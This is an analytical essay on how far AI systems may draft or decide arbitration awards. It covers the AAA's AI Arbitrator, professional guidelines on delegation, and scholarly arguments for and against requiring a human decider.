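# Human control over AI in arbitration and mediation, and how much decision authority machines may hold

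## What it means to let a machine decide a dispute

Arbitration is a private process in which the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of one or more arbitrators. Businesses use it instead of going to court over building work, sales, insurance and joint ventures, and many companies write it into their standard terms for customers and staff. Arbitrators now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise case files, analyse evidence and draft decisions. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the largest arbitration providers, has offered a procedure in which an AI system drafts the decision and a person reviews and signs it. Whether the person or the machine decides such a case depends on what counts as deciding and what counts as control.

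### Who decides, and what makes the result binding

In arbitration, a tribunal of usually one or three members decides the dispute. A three-member tribunal can normally decide by majority. An arbitral institution such as the AAA administers the case by keeping the file, collecting the fees and appointing arbitrators where the parties cannot agree on them, but it does not traditionally decide the merits. The tribunal's decision, called the award, is binding because the parties agreed to be bound and because the law upholds that agreement through national arbitration statutes and the New York Convention of 1958. Under the Convention, more than 170 states recognise and enforce foreign awards. A court can set an award aside (American lawyers say "vacate") on narrow grounds such as bias or the denial of a fair hearing. In most countries it will not do so merely because the arbitrator got the facts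 or the law wrong, so such mistakes usually stand.

In mediation, by contrast, a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement but does not impose one. The parties are bound only if they sign a contract at the end.

Expert determination and statutory adjudication are both close to arbitration. In expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to answer a defined question, often a technical one, such as what a block of shares is worth or whether a turbine meets its specification. The answer binds the parties as a term of their contract, so the winner generally enforces it by suing on the contract and cannot rely on the New York Convention. Statutory adjudication exists mainly in construction. In the United Kingdom, an Act of 1996 gives a party to most construction contracts the right to a quick ruling from an adjudicator, normally within 28 days, and Singapore and the Australian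 states have comparable schemes. The ruling binds for the time being, so the loser must pay now but may reopen the whole dispute later before a court or an arbitrator. An error by a machine would therefore do the least harm in mediation, where either side can refuse the proposal, and the most in arbitration, where the decision is rarely reconsidered.

### The steps of a decision

Suppose a drywall subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra work, and the general contractor refuses to pay because nobody signed a written change order. A sole arbitrator does roughly eight things. She reads the contract, emails, invoices and site photographs. She summarises each side's case. She identifies the issues: whether the contract required a written order, whether the general contractor waived that requirement, and what the work was worth. She finds the facts, such as whether the site manager told the crew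 to go ahead. She chooses the governing law and applies it to decide whether conduct can waive a requirement of writing. She reaches an outcome, say $45,000. She writes reasons. Then she signs the text, which makes it an award.

In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, an article of June 2026, the AAA writes that a good arbitrator "does not simply summarize what each side said" but also weighs the arguments, applies the law and explains the outcome. That treats the early steps in the list above as information processing and the later ones as judgement.

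An error in one step can carry into the next. If the site manager's "go ahead" is in an email, exhibit 31, and a machine's summary leaves it out, an arbitrator who works from the summary will find no waiver. Even if she then applies the law, reaches the outcome and writes the reasons herself, the omission will have decided the case. The AAA seems aware of this risk. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* reports that the association's standards for AI use instruct arbitrators to rely on direct review of the evidence.

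An arbitrator can decide a dispute without writing reasons, the step at the other end of the list. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris now lets parties in its fastest procedure opt for an award without them. But writing reasons also tests the decision. Judges have long complained of opinions that "won't write", meaning that when they try to set down the reasons, they find that the outcome has none. An arbitrator who receives finished reasons from a machine never faces that test.

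### A scale of delegation

A seven-level scale describes how many of these separate steps a machine performs and whether a person must adopt the result before it becomes binding.

| Level | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerical help | Sorts documents, drafts routine letters, fills in templates | All eight steps |
| 2. Summaries | Condenses the record and each side's case | Identify the issues and do everything after that |
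| 3. Issue lists and legal analysis | Proposes the questions to decide and analyses evidence and law on each | Reach the outcome, write the reasons, sign |
| 4. Full draft under human review | Proposes the outcome, the sum and the reasons | Check, change or rewrite the draft, then sign |
| 5. Voting AI member | Casts a minority of the votes, for example one of three | Hold the majority of the votes |
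| 6. AI majority | Casts most of the votes | Deliberate, vote and dissent |
| 7. Autonomous AI decision | Produces the binding outcome alone | Agree to the procedure beforehand; challenge the result in court |

Machines already commonly help with clerical work. In slides from April 2025, the American Arbitration Association listed document classification, letter generation and award templates among its uses of automation. Similar tools exist for mediation, such as one for drafting agreements to mediate, which the association launched in May 2026 (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

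At the first four levels, the decision is AI-assisted, meaning that a person makes and signs it after using AI for part of the work. This changes when the AI goes from writing a full draft for human review to voting as a member of the tribunal. A reviewer can discard a draft, but on a mixed tribunal, where both people and AI systems vote, no single human member can cancel the AI's vote. If two human arbitrators disagree, the AI member's vote decides the outcome. A tribunal with an AI majority could bind the parties even if every human member objected.

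The scale measures the machine's formal place in the process, not its influence or the binding force of its output. An AI member that two human colleagues routinely outvote may affect fewer results than a draft that an arbitrator signs without reading. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, that returns a simulated decision based on one party's documents (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The system produces this outcome without a human intermediary, but it is not an autonomous AI decision in the sense used here because it binds nobody.

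### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The AI Arbitrator is the best-documented example of a machine writing a full draft for a human to review. The AAA and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), opened it on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first AI arbitrator that a major institution had used to decide outcomes. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It initially excluded cases with live witnesses or complex facts, and its fact sheet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) answered "Not yet" to the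 question of whether the system suited complex or subjective cases.

The AAA has since extended the service to commercial cases, according to its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, but still limits it to two-party disputes decided on documents. In May 2026, Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, had still described the move beyond construction as something for later in the year. The AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 add that the platform takes only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California. The product page advertises savings in time and cost. It does not give the number of cases or how often arbitrators change the drafts, although the law firm Travers Smith had pointed out that parties would want to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the machine's decision in each case.

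Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force in their present form since 18 February 2026, the claimant files the claim, pays $2,500 and agrees to the procedure. The respondent then has ten business days to agree. If it declines, an existing AAA clause sends the dispute to ordinary arbitration. The National Law Review points out that such a clause does not by itself commit anyone to the AI process. Once both sides agree, they exchange written submissions at intervals of ten business days. The system summarises their claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. In its launch announcement, the AAA calls the parties "the first level of human oversight".

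The system also selects the human arbitrator who reviews its output, choosing from the AAA's national roster, which people drew up. If a party objects, on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes that arbitrator and the system selects another.

The arbitrator's work comes in stages, which the AAA sets out on its product page:

1. The system drafts summaries of the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits them.
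2. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analyses.
3. The system drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and the split of the costs.
4. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs.

The award is due within five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties can correct a misreading of their own submissions, but they never see the issue analysis or the draft award, so they learn of a bad inference only from the signed award. By then, the AAA's rules let the arbitrator correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

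The arbitrator settles the list of issues before any analysis exists, so she uses her judgement at the point where an omission would do most damage. An arbitrator who received only a finished draft would not have that chance. But this safeguard depends on software, which has had faults. In the July release, the AAA fixed one that had let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before completing the required feedback on the key issues. It listed others as still open. The issue analysis sometimes fails to appear, and the screen sometimes wrongly indicates that the claimant filed no position statement. The AAA asks users who encounter these faults to get in touch so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has the full material.

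### Three meanings of human control

The AAA's own descriptions of who decides differ. Under Rule R-2(c), the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", but the AAA writes on its page *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* that the system "does not make case decisions on its own". In an interview the AAA published as *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the host suggested to Bridget McCormack, who led the association when the tool launched, that such a dispute is "essentially resolved by AI". She answered "Yes, but", and pointed to the human in the loop.

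All of these can be true at once, because people use "human control" for three different things.

One is formal authority, the recognised power to turn a text into a binding decision. Here the arbitrator holds all of it. She may rewrite every word of the machine's draft, and it has no legal force until she signs it as an award.

Another is the practical ability to change the outcome. Besides permission, the arbitrator needs access to the record, competence in the subject and enough time to see that something is wrong. Omer Er, a New York arbitration lawyer, argues in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that the arbitrator's task shifts from deciding the case afresh to assessing a machine's reasoning, and he warns against passively endorsing it. The AAA trains its arbitrators for the task, but Mondaq's *Would You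 Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* observed in March 2026 that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply they must review. The $2,500 price covers both the AAA's administrative fees and the arbitrator's pay, and even the whole sum would buy only five hours of review at, say, $500 an hour. That may be plenty for one disputed invoice but is not enough for a box of site records.

The last is responsibility for the decision afterwards. In its 2025 fact sheet, the AAA holds the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for catching and correcting the AI's errors before the award issues, and adds that accountability "stays human". Yet under Rule R-12 the parties agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything done or left undone in the case, and that they will not call either to testify about it. Arbitrators had wide immunity long before AI, with good reason, since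 losing parties would otherwise sue them. But responsibility here therefore consists of a name on the award, a duty to be impartial and diligent, and a professional reputation. If the AI's draft was wrong and the arbitrator missed it, the losing party cannot claim damages from anyone and must try to have the award set aside.

The AAA, however, used to only administer cases, and now it also builds, trains and maintains the system that writes the first draft of the decision. Er calls this an institutional delegation of the judicial function. The AAA has no formal authority over the outcome of any single case, but its choices about training data and the order of the screens may affect more outcomes than any one arbitrator does.

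A person can have some of the three kinds of control without the others. An arbitrator who signs a draft after reading it for two minutes has complete formal authority and bears whatever responsibility there is, but has almost no practical control. If the two AI members of a three-member tribunal agree, the human member can vote and write a dissent but cannot change the result. When an AI decides autonomously, nobody has any of the three kinds of control at the moment of decision. Human control is then limited to the parties' choice to enter the procedure and a court's power to annul the decision.

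## The view that a person must decide

The professional guidelines for arbitrators all require a person to decide the dispute. People who accept this rule disagree about how much of the work before the decision a machine may do. The more common position, assist-only, lets an arbitrator use AI for many tasks as long as she makes the decision herself. A stricter position, clerical-only, keeps AI out of the reasoning. In the drywall case, an assist-only arbitrator could have a system summarise the emails and suggest arguments about waiver before she ruled, while a clerical-only arbitrator could use it only for tasks such as checking her spelling and addition.

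### The case for help without delegation

The non-delegation rule requires an arbitrator to decide the case personally, because the parties appointed her for her own judgement, but it has never required her to work alone. Arbitrators use textbooks and legal databases, and in larger cases a tribunal secretary, usually a junior lawyer, may review authorities and summarise the parties' submissions. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. An arbitrator may ask a system to find authorities on limitation clauses, since that is research. She may also ask it for arguments against her tentative reading of a contract, if she then weighs them herself. But she is asking the system to judge the case for her if she uses a prompt such as "Which party has the stronger argument?"

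Refusing AI's help also has a drawback. The *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, lists detecting conflicting statements in large sets of documents among the benefits of AI. An arbitrator with a few hours and a thousand emails will miss some of these conflicts. If a search tool would have found exhibit 31, the site manager's "go ahead", then banning the tool keeps the arbitrator's work her own but harms the subcontractor.

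An assist-only rule also makes one person answerable for everything. Aceris Law points out that a tribunal secretary is an identified person, and the rules address that person's duties of independence and confidentiality, while an AI system has no equivalent personal duties. Only the arbitrator can take responsibility for the system's errors, so Ciarb makes her responsible for every aspect of the award, whatever tools she used.

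Some support for this position is provisional. Justice Kristina Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, described a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decision-making "at least for the present". The National Academy of Arbitrators, whose members decide disputes between employers and unions, bases its call for caution partly on a Stanford study in which legal research tools sold as free of invented material still produced it between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did so 43% of the time. The academy accepts that later tools may do better. Lower error rates would weaken the objection that AI makes things up, but not the argument that the parties chose this arbitrator and nobody else. The guidelines use both arguments and seldom separate them.

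### What the guidelines permit and forbid

The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC) issued its guidelines in 2024. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm followed in October of that year with its *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence*. The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) addresses administrators, lawyers and arbitrators together in its *AAAi Standards*. The newest of these texts is Opinion No. 28 in the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Advisory Opinions*, dated 28 March 2026.

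| Body | What an arbitrator may use AI for | What she may not do | What she must tell the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC | Assistance that does not replace her own analysis of facts, law and evidence | Delegate any part of her personal mandate | Nothing in general, but she must disclose AI-generated information from outside the record before relying on it |
| Ciarb | Processing the submitted information more accurately and efficiently | Give up decision-making powers; she should also avoid delegating legal analysis or research that could influence a decision | She should consult them first, and do without the tool if they disagree |
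| SCC Arbitration Institute | Support for decision-making, if she reviews the output | Delegate the decision or the reasoning leading to it | She is encouraged to disclose any use in researching, interpreting or applying facts and law |
| AAA-ICDR | Translation, scheduling, organising evidence and other tasks, with checks against the sources | Rely too heavily on AI, or let summaries overshadow her own reading of the evidence | How AI informs her process |
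| National Academy of Arbitrators | Research, grammar checks, and a search for inconsistencies after her own review of the record | Delegate any decision-making function without both parties' consent | Any use for research, summaries or drafting an award, but not for proofreading |

The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) published a note in April 2025 under which arbitrators must keep full control over any decision that might affect the proceedings, including procedural rulings and the award. VIAC calls the note non-binding, and it applies only if the parties and the arbitrators adopt it. The SCC Arbitration Institute likewise offers guidance "without imposing specific obligations". The academy's opinion has more force for its members because it interprets a code of professional responsibility that already binds them.

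These texts differ on what an arbitrator may not delegate. Under SVAMC's Guideline 6, as Aceris Law reports it, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part" of the mandate. *AI in Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises the same guideline as protecting the "ultimate decision-making function". That is a much narrower rule, since an arbitrator could delegate the reading of the evidence and still make the ultimate decision. The SCC Arbitration Institute's guide says that tribunals cannot delegate their reasoning or their decision "to anyone or anything". It does not seem to limit AI to clerical work, however, because it lists summaries and the analysis of evidence among current uses and asks tribunals to verify the output. It seems to treat a summary as material for the reasoning and not as part of it.

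Ciarb's wording is the hardest to apply. It advises tribunals against delegating tasks such as legal analysis, research and the interpretation of facts "if such use could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Legal research that could not influence a decision would be pointless, so a strict reading would rule out almost all such delegation. But in the next paragraph Ciarb tells arbitrators to do their own research and use AI-generated information as a supportive tool. The two passages are consistent if the arbitrator does the research and the machine only adds to it. Ciarb's discussion of risks supports that reading, because it treats searching the parties' documents for evidence as far less risky than asking a tool to decide an issue.

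Ciarb also provides a model procedural order, which classifies as "high risk" any use of AI that might have a non-human influence on the award, even if the award would remain enforceable. Before such a use, the tribunal must give notice and allow the parties 14 days to comment in writing, and either party may ask for a hearing. If there is a hearing, the tribunal must then explain its safeguards in a written decision within 14 days or do without the tool. The order allows a list of exempt uses. Without one, the procedure could easily cost more than the tool saves in a $60,000 dispute.

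The academy defines decision-making most broadly. Its Opinion No. 28 includes any step in which AI "helps the arbitrator to formulate a draft or final decision". Drawing on an opinion from the 1980s about human assistants, it adds that decision-making starts with finding the facts. Suppose an arbitrator has a system summarise the drywall emails before she reads them. Under SVAMC's guidelines she would not have to disclose this, because the emails are already in the record. Under the academy's opinion she would, and she would also need both parties' consent if the summary helped her decide what the site manager had said. The boundary is still uncertain, because the academy lists AI research that identifies relevant case law as a use that may be acceptable and does not mention consent, although finding the right case usually helps an arbitrator formulate her decision.

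The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) surveyed 219 of its members in late 2024 and found that few used AI tools and many were unfamiliar with them, though there was some interest in using them for summarisation. The academy now requires members to disclose certain uses of AI, including summarising transcripts and evidence.

The bar on delegation in the academy's code and the SCC Arbitration Institute's guide is firmly worded, but it works largely as a default that the parties can change. The academy's code allows an arbitrator who is short of time to propose sharing the decision-making with a human assistant, as long as she does not pressure the parties to agree. Any agreement between the parties overrides the SCC's guide where the two conflict. Ciarb is more cautious and leaves the arbitrator to decide whether to go ahead with a particular use of AI even after the parties have agreed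 to it.

### Rules written for human assistants

Some of the largest institutions have no separate rule on AI. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC)'s most substantial rule revision in a decade took effect on 1 June 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* notes that the new rules never mention AI, but argues that their general provisions still govern it, especially those on tribunal secretaries. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) surveyed nine organisations in February, including the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) and the centres in Singapore and Hong Kong, and noted that not every institution had guidance specific to AI.

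If the rules for secretaries are the test, how much an arbitrator may leave to a machine depends on the institution. Under the LCIA's 2020 rules, as quoted by Aceris Law, a tribunal may "under no circumstances" delegate its decision-making to a secretary. But the LCIA's guidance allows a secretary to prepare the first draft of an award if the parties approve and the tribunal supervises. Under the ICC's guidance, a tribunal that uses a secretary must still review the file personally and draft its own decisions. By analogy, an LCIA arbitrator might accept a first draft from a machine with the parties' approval, while an ICC arbitrator would find one much harder to justify.

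The analogy has limits. A secretary who skips a folder of emails because it looks irrelevant can tell the arbitrator. A system that leaves out the same folder may give no sign of it, so the arbitrator would have to check the summary against the record, which reduces the time the summary saves. A court in Québec has already annulled an award whose reasoning relied on authorities that an AI tool had invented.

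### Meliniotis's argument for a human author

In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, an article on construction disputes under English law, Harry Meliniotis (2026) makes the fullest case for limiting AI to clerical work. He sets aside invented authorities and misread evidence as problems that better systems will probably solve. Drawing on several accounts of what judging involves, he argues that even a machine that was quicker, more accurate and more consistent than most arbitrators could not adjudicate.

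He begins with Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a general rule requires in a particular, untidy situation. An arbitrator in the drywall case has to judge how much a hurried "go ahead" on a building site should count against a clause requiring written orders. Meliniotis says she does this by perceiving which facts matter and then committing herself to a view while still uncertain. A machine finds patterns in data and produces text that resembles reasoning, but it doesn't perceive any fact as important or commit itself to a view.

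The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a judge in a hard case must find the principles that both fit the existing law and justify it. Meliniotis infers that the judge must be able to say in good faith that the result is her best judgement of what justice requires. In his view, this moral claim entitles the state to enforce the result. An AI system does not believe the reasons it produces, so nobody has made that claim, even when the system's answer is correct.

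An author can also answer for her decisions. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, described law as a practice in which officials should follow published rules, and Meliniotis adds that such officials can take criticism and change how they act. He separates this responsibility from liability. Even an arbitrator who is immune from claims takes on professional and moral responsibility for an award by signing it. Meliniotis says that passing this responsibility to the developer would be a legal fiction.

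Finally, Meliniotis argues that a machine can only simulate the exchange of reasons that makes a decision legitimate. He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a decision is legitimate when it comes out of a process in which people give reasons to one another and receive an answer that even the loser could regard as reasonable. He also cites Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, which found that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believe that the decision-maker listened. Tyler's finding supports the argument less than Habermas's theory does, because it concerns what people believe, and a losing party might feel heard by a machine that dealt with every one of its points.

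Meliniotis defends two threshold conditions for a legitimate award, which the parties cannot waive. The result must have a responsible human author who can own it as his or her judgement and answer for it. The process must also remain under enough judicial supervision for a court to treat the result as a legal determination rather than just ratify an output. He thinks wisdom, empathy and eloquence improve an arbitrator's work, but an award can be legitimate without them.

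Given his list of conditions, Meliniotis's argument rests on the fact that a person made the decision and can be held responsible for it. English law lets parties agree to an award without reasons, and he accepts that courts will generally enforce one. A human arbitrator's unexplained award of $45,000 can therefore pass his test, while a machine's fully reasoned award of the same sum must fail, so the exchange of reasons cannot be what separates them. Practical wisdom cannot separate them either, since he says that nobody has to prove an arbitrator wise.

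### From author to publisher

Meliniotis considers AI assistance a greater danger than the fully autonomous machine. An adjudicator with hundreds of pages to read and little time might have a system extract the issues and draft a decision. By the time she reads the draft, the system has already selected which delays matter, which notices are central and how to paraphrase each side. He argues that those choices will anchor her thinking, a claim that experiments can test. If the drafts are usually plausible, she has less reason to work through the dispute independently, and over time she becomes less able to do so. She ends up editing decisions instead of writing them, and at worst only signs them.

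That change would also weaken the case against full automation, which depends on a person interpreting the law, weighing the reasons and taking responsibility for the result. Once human arbitrators leave most of this work to machines, their defenders can no longer cite it as the difference between a human tribunal and an automated one. Meliniotis predicts that when machines outperform most tribunals, those who championed AI assistance will struggle to explain why anyone still needs to sign, and that insisting on a signature will look "sentimental at best, opportunistic at worst".

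He therefore restricts the use of AI in the steps before the decision as well as in the decision itself. Arbitrators may use AI for "genuinely trivial, clerical or presentational aspects of the process". At most, it may help them express conclusions they have already reached independently. They should not have it condense the parties' cases, pick out the issues, assess the evidence, decide which side's arguments are better or work out the reasons. They also may not use it for any such thinking without telling the parties and letting them respond, just as they could not privately ask an old friend for a view on an issue in dispute.

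The AAA's AI Arbitrator crosses this line when it produces its first summary. Meliniotis grants that the AAA recognises the problem, since it asks the parties to confirm the summaries. He doubts that this step will protect them for long, because opposing parties rarely agree that a summary has captured their case, and institutions will be under pressure to move faster.

The two positions differ on how a person becomes the author of a decision. Ciarb's template agreement requires the tribunal to "assume paternity and responsibility" for the relevant AI output, as though a person could become its author by checking and accepting it. Meliniotis holds that the person must do the thinking first. He is not entirely consistent, though. In discussing the threshold conditions, he writes that machine output cannot merit enforcement unless it is "adopted and owned by a person", which suggests that adoption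 might be enough. One way to reconcile the passages is to read his ban on AI summaries as advice to the profession, not as a test of whether an award is valid. His conclusion supports this reading, because there he asks courts to insist on human adjudication and professional bodies to separate clerical help from thinking.

His argument about framing also supports a narrower ban than the one he proposes. A machine's summary can anchor an arbitrator who reads it before the documents, but it cannot have the same effect on one who has already read the record and written down her own view of the issues. The academy allows an arbitrator who has completed her own review and summary to ask AI to find inconsistencies or omissions in the record, such as a reference to an exhibit that does not exist, and then verify what it finds. Meliniotis could answer that an arbitrator who expects a machine to catch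 her omissions will read less carefully. That risk would justify watching the practice closely, but it is a weaker objection than the claim that the machine has already framed the case.

A consistent clerical-only rule would also have to restrict the ordinary work of human secretaries. A secretary who writes the first summary chooses what to emphasise, just as a machine does. If an arbitrator stops being the author of a decision when she relies on a machine's summary, it is hard to see why she remains the author when she relies on a junior lawyer's. The secretary's judgement cannot replace the arbitrator's, even though she is a person who can answer questions about it, because neither the parties nor the institution appointed her to decide the case.

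### If the machine's decision is just as good

Functionalists object that the source of a decision should not matter if the decision is equally good. Meliniotis associates the objection with Horst Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis, who wrote about the disappearing human arbitrator in 2020. If an arbitrator and a machine wrote identical awards of $45,000 in the drywall case, the general contractor would owe the same sum for the same stated reasons, and it is not obvious what the machine's award would lack.

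Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, made the objection most directly in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposed to judge the machine by its work, in a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. If a program could regularly beat human judges at writing persuasive opinions, and its operators could protect it against hacking, then people should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgement produced the opinions. Volokh can therefore agree with Meliniotis's whole description of the machine, including its inability to believe what it writes, and still accept it as a judge.

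However, persuasiveness is a doubtful measure. An opinion that never mentions exhibit 31 may read very well, and an evaluator who compares only the opinions, without knowing the record, would not notice the omission. This objection weakens Volokh's test but doesn't refute functionalism, because a functionalist can ask for a better test.

Meliniotis argues that even a perfect test of quality would measure the wrong thing, because somebody must be able to answer for the award. The strength of this argument depends on what answering for an award involves. Despite her immunity, an arbitrator can lose her reputation and future appointments, and a party can challenge her for bias before the award. A developer can correct or withdraw a faulty system. Retraining the system may do more than criticising an arbitrator for someone who mainly wants fewer mistakes in the next case, but it does nothing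 for someone who thinks the losing party is owed a person who stands behind the decision. I don't expect any measurement of accuracy to settle that disagreement.

Defenders of assist-only can reply more simply that the parties appointed a particular person and should get her judgement. This is a strong argument against an arbitrator secretly letting a machine decide, but it fails when both parties knowingly chose the machine, because they then get what they agreed to. Defenders of clerical-only can still object in that case, since Meliniotis holds that the parties cannot waive the need for a human author.

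### If human judging is no better

Realists dispute the comparison between human and machine decision-makers because arbitrators and judges may decide by instinct and look for reasons afterwards, and nobody can inspect their thinking. Meliniotis cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who asked in 2018 whether people hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet. If they do, the case for a human author relies on an idealised view of how judges decide.

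Meliniotis concedes most of the facts. He replies that his argument does not require human decision-makers to be always wise, sincere or transparent, only that they can hold an office, regard themselves as bound by its rules and respond to criticism. A machine, unlike a human arbitrator, has no relation to the ideals of judging and so cannot fall short of them. This reply preserves the distinction between human and machine, but it will not satisfy a realist who asked what practical good the distinction does.

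His more practical reply is that human biases vary from person to person, and each arbitrator must disclose conflicts and can be challenged. A system's bias comes from its training and design and can recur in every case it handles. If one system drafted awards for a whole industry and slightly undervalued oral instructions, every subcontractor who had relied on a site manager's word would lose a little. With several hundred human arbitrators, some would lean the other way.

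This is probably his best argument against the realist, but it is partly about results, since it depends on how many different systems institutions use and how far their errors coincide. That fits poorly with his claim that the case against machines does not rest on their performance. He also overstates his case when he says that nobody can meaningfully inspect or contest a machine's bias. A tester with access to a system can run the same dispute through it a thousand times, changing only the claimant's name or the order of the exhibits. Nobody can do this with a human arbitrator, who cannot be made to forget a case and decide it again. A losing party, however, may have no way to get access to the system.

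The realist objection may be a bigger problem for the assist-only position. Ciarb asks arbitrators to verify AI output and keep their judgement free from confirmation bias. But if people often find reasons for conclusions they reached in some other way, an arbitrator who receives a persuasive AI draft may sincerely believe she has tested it when she has only found reasons to agree. Her statement that the judgement was her own would be poor evidence that it was. A rule requiring her to record her view before she sees the AI output would at least allow the two to be compared.

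### Whether anyone is owed a human decider

Aziz Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, asked a more general question in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Despite the title, he found no general justification for such a right. He was writing about governments that use predictive systems in areas such as welfare and bail, and he examined four possible grounds:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
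- The people affected have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons.
- Machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned, or insufficiently fitted to the individual.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than those they directly concern.

Huq concluded that none of these supports a general right to a human decider. To find the limits on machine decisions, he looked at what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. They would then object to how the system performs, for example that it discriminates, rather than to a machine making the decision.

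Huq and Volokh both reject the claim that only a person may decide. Volokh would judge a system by whether its opinions persuade. Huq's remedy would also cover a system whose opinions persuade everyone but are wrong too often for one group of litigants, so it offers the losing party more protection. Meliniotis cites neither. His second and third grounds for human judging, authorship and answerability, do not appear in quite that form among Huq's four. He could argue that Huq considered the benefits of a human decision but not the office of the person who makes it.

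Huq's conclusion does not transfer directly to arbitration. A person applying for bail has not chosen the decision-maker, whereas two companies that agree to an AI arbitrator have, which makes it harder to say that either owes the other a human one. The tasks also differ, because the predictive tools Huq discusses estimated outcomes for individuals, while an AI arbitrator interprets a contract and writes reasons. Meliniotis answers the point about choice by arguing that an award also involves the state, since the winner can ask a court to seize the loser's assets. He denies that a contract can oblige the state to use that power for a decision that no person has made.

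## The view that parties may hand some decisions to a machine

Supporters of permitted delegation think that the parties to a dispute may agree to let a machine decide it. They answer Meliniotis by pointing out that courts already enforce the decision of a private individual, perhaps a retired engineer, because two companies agreed to be bound by it. If the companies can agree to that, supporters say, they can also agree to be bound by a program's decision. Some supporters would allow this for any dispute. Others hold a graded view, in which how much authority a machine may have depends on the kind of dispute.

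### What parties can already agree to

*Don't Kill the Baby!* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 US statute that makes arbitration agreements enforceable, lets parties appoint an AI system as arbitrator if both consent. Broyde and Mei rely on a 1994 remark by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, that parties "can stipulate whatever procedures they want" short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", a panel of three monkeys. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), however, concludes that courts cannot enforce AI-only awards under the Act as it now stands.

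American parties have used this freedom inventively. In a desk arbitration, the arbitrator decides from documents without meeting anyone. In a bracketed arbitration, the parties fix a minimum and a maximum beforehand, and an award outside that range moves to the nearer limit. In baseball arbitration, named after the sport's salary disputes, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must pick one. If the drywall subcontractor asked for $55,000 and the general contractor offered $20,000, an arbitrator who thought the work worth $45,000 could not award that sum and would presumably choose $55,000.

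Parties can also waive reasons, as Meliniotis accepts, and in England they can exclude the statutory appeal on a point of law. If they make all these waivers, the human arbitrator reads some papers, picks one of two numbers, gives no reasons and faces no appeal on the law. Supporters of delegation ask what that arbitrator still gives the parties that a machine could not.

Meliniotis would say they get somebody responsible for the choice. But the consent argument has its own problem, because Posner's joke depends on consent having limits. Two people could agree to an ordeal as easily as to a hearing. An ordeal is presumably unacceptable because holding a hot iron has nothing to do with who broke the contract. A machine that reads the contract and the emails is better than the iron only if its results follow from what it has read. Anyone who relies on consent therefore also has to show that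 the machine decides on the merits, and does so reasonably well.

### An equal result from a different source

Eidenmueller and Varesis (2020), in *What is an Arbitration?*, argue that nothing in the concept of arbitration requires human control or even human input. Varesis (2020), in a summary of the paper on an Oxford law blog, also titled *What is an Arbitration?*, argues that arbitrators have been human because modern arbitration developed in the twentieth century, when only people could do the job. On this view, a system that can run a fair process and give a binding decision performs the same functions, so the law should permit it. In 2020 the paper presented such systems as a prediction.

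The summary also contains a premise that opponents can use. Varesis calls the concept of arbitration "normatively loaded", meaning that it reflects what scholars, practitioners and lawmakers think the process is for. If they think one of its functions is to give the loser a person who answers for the decision, a machine does not perform every function, however good its awards are. *Possibility for AI Arbitrators to Replace Human Arbitrators* (Al Fatayri, 2026) lists several countries, including France, whose laws require arbitrators to be natural persons. Eidenmueller and Varesis could reply that such laws reflect an old assumption. The argument from function cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which functions to count.

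A claim of equal quality also needs evidence from real disputes. Broyde and Mei maintain that AI decides more accurately than people and cite, among other work, an experiment with 480 participants on spotting fake reviews. The model alone was right 86.3% of the time, people alone 54.6%, and people working with the model 74%. The experimenters knew which reviews were fake, but there is no known correct answer against which to check a ruling on whether a hurried "go ahead" waived a clause requiring written orders. Broyde and Mei themselves call for research that compares AI arbitration with human arbitration.

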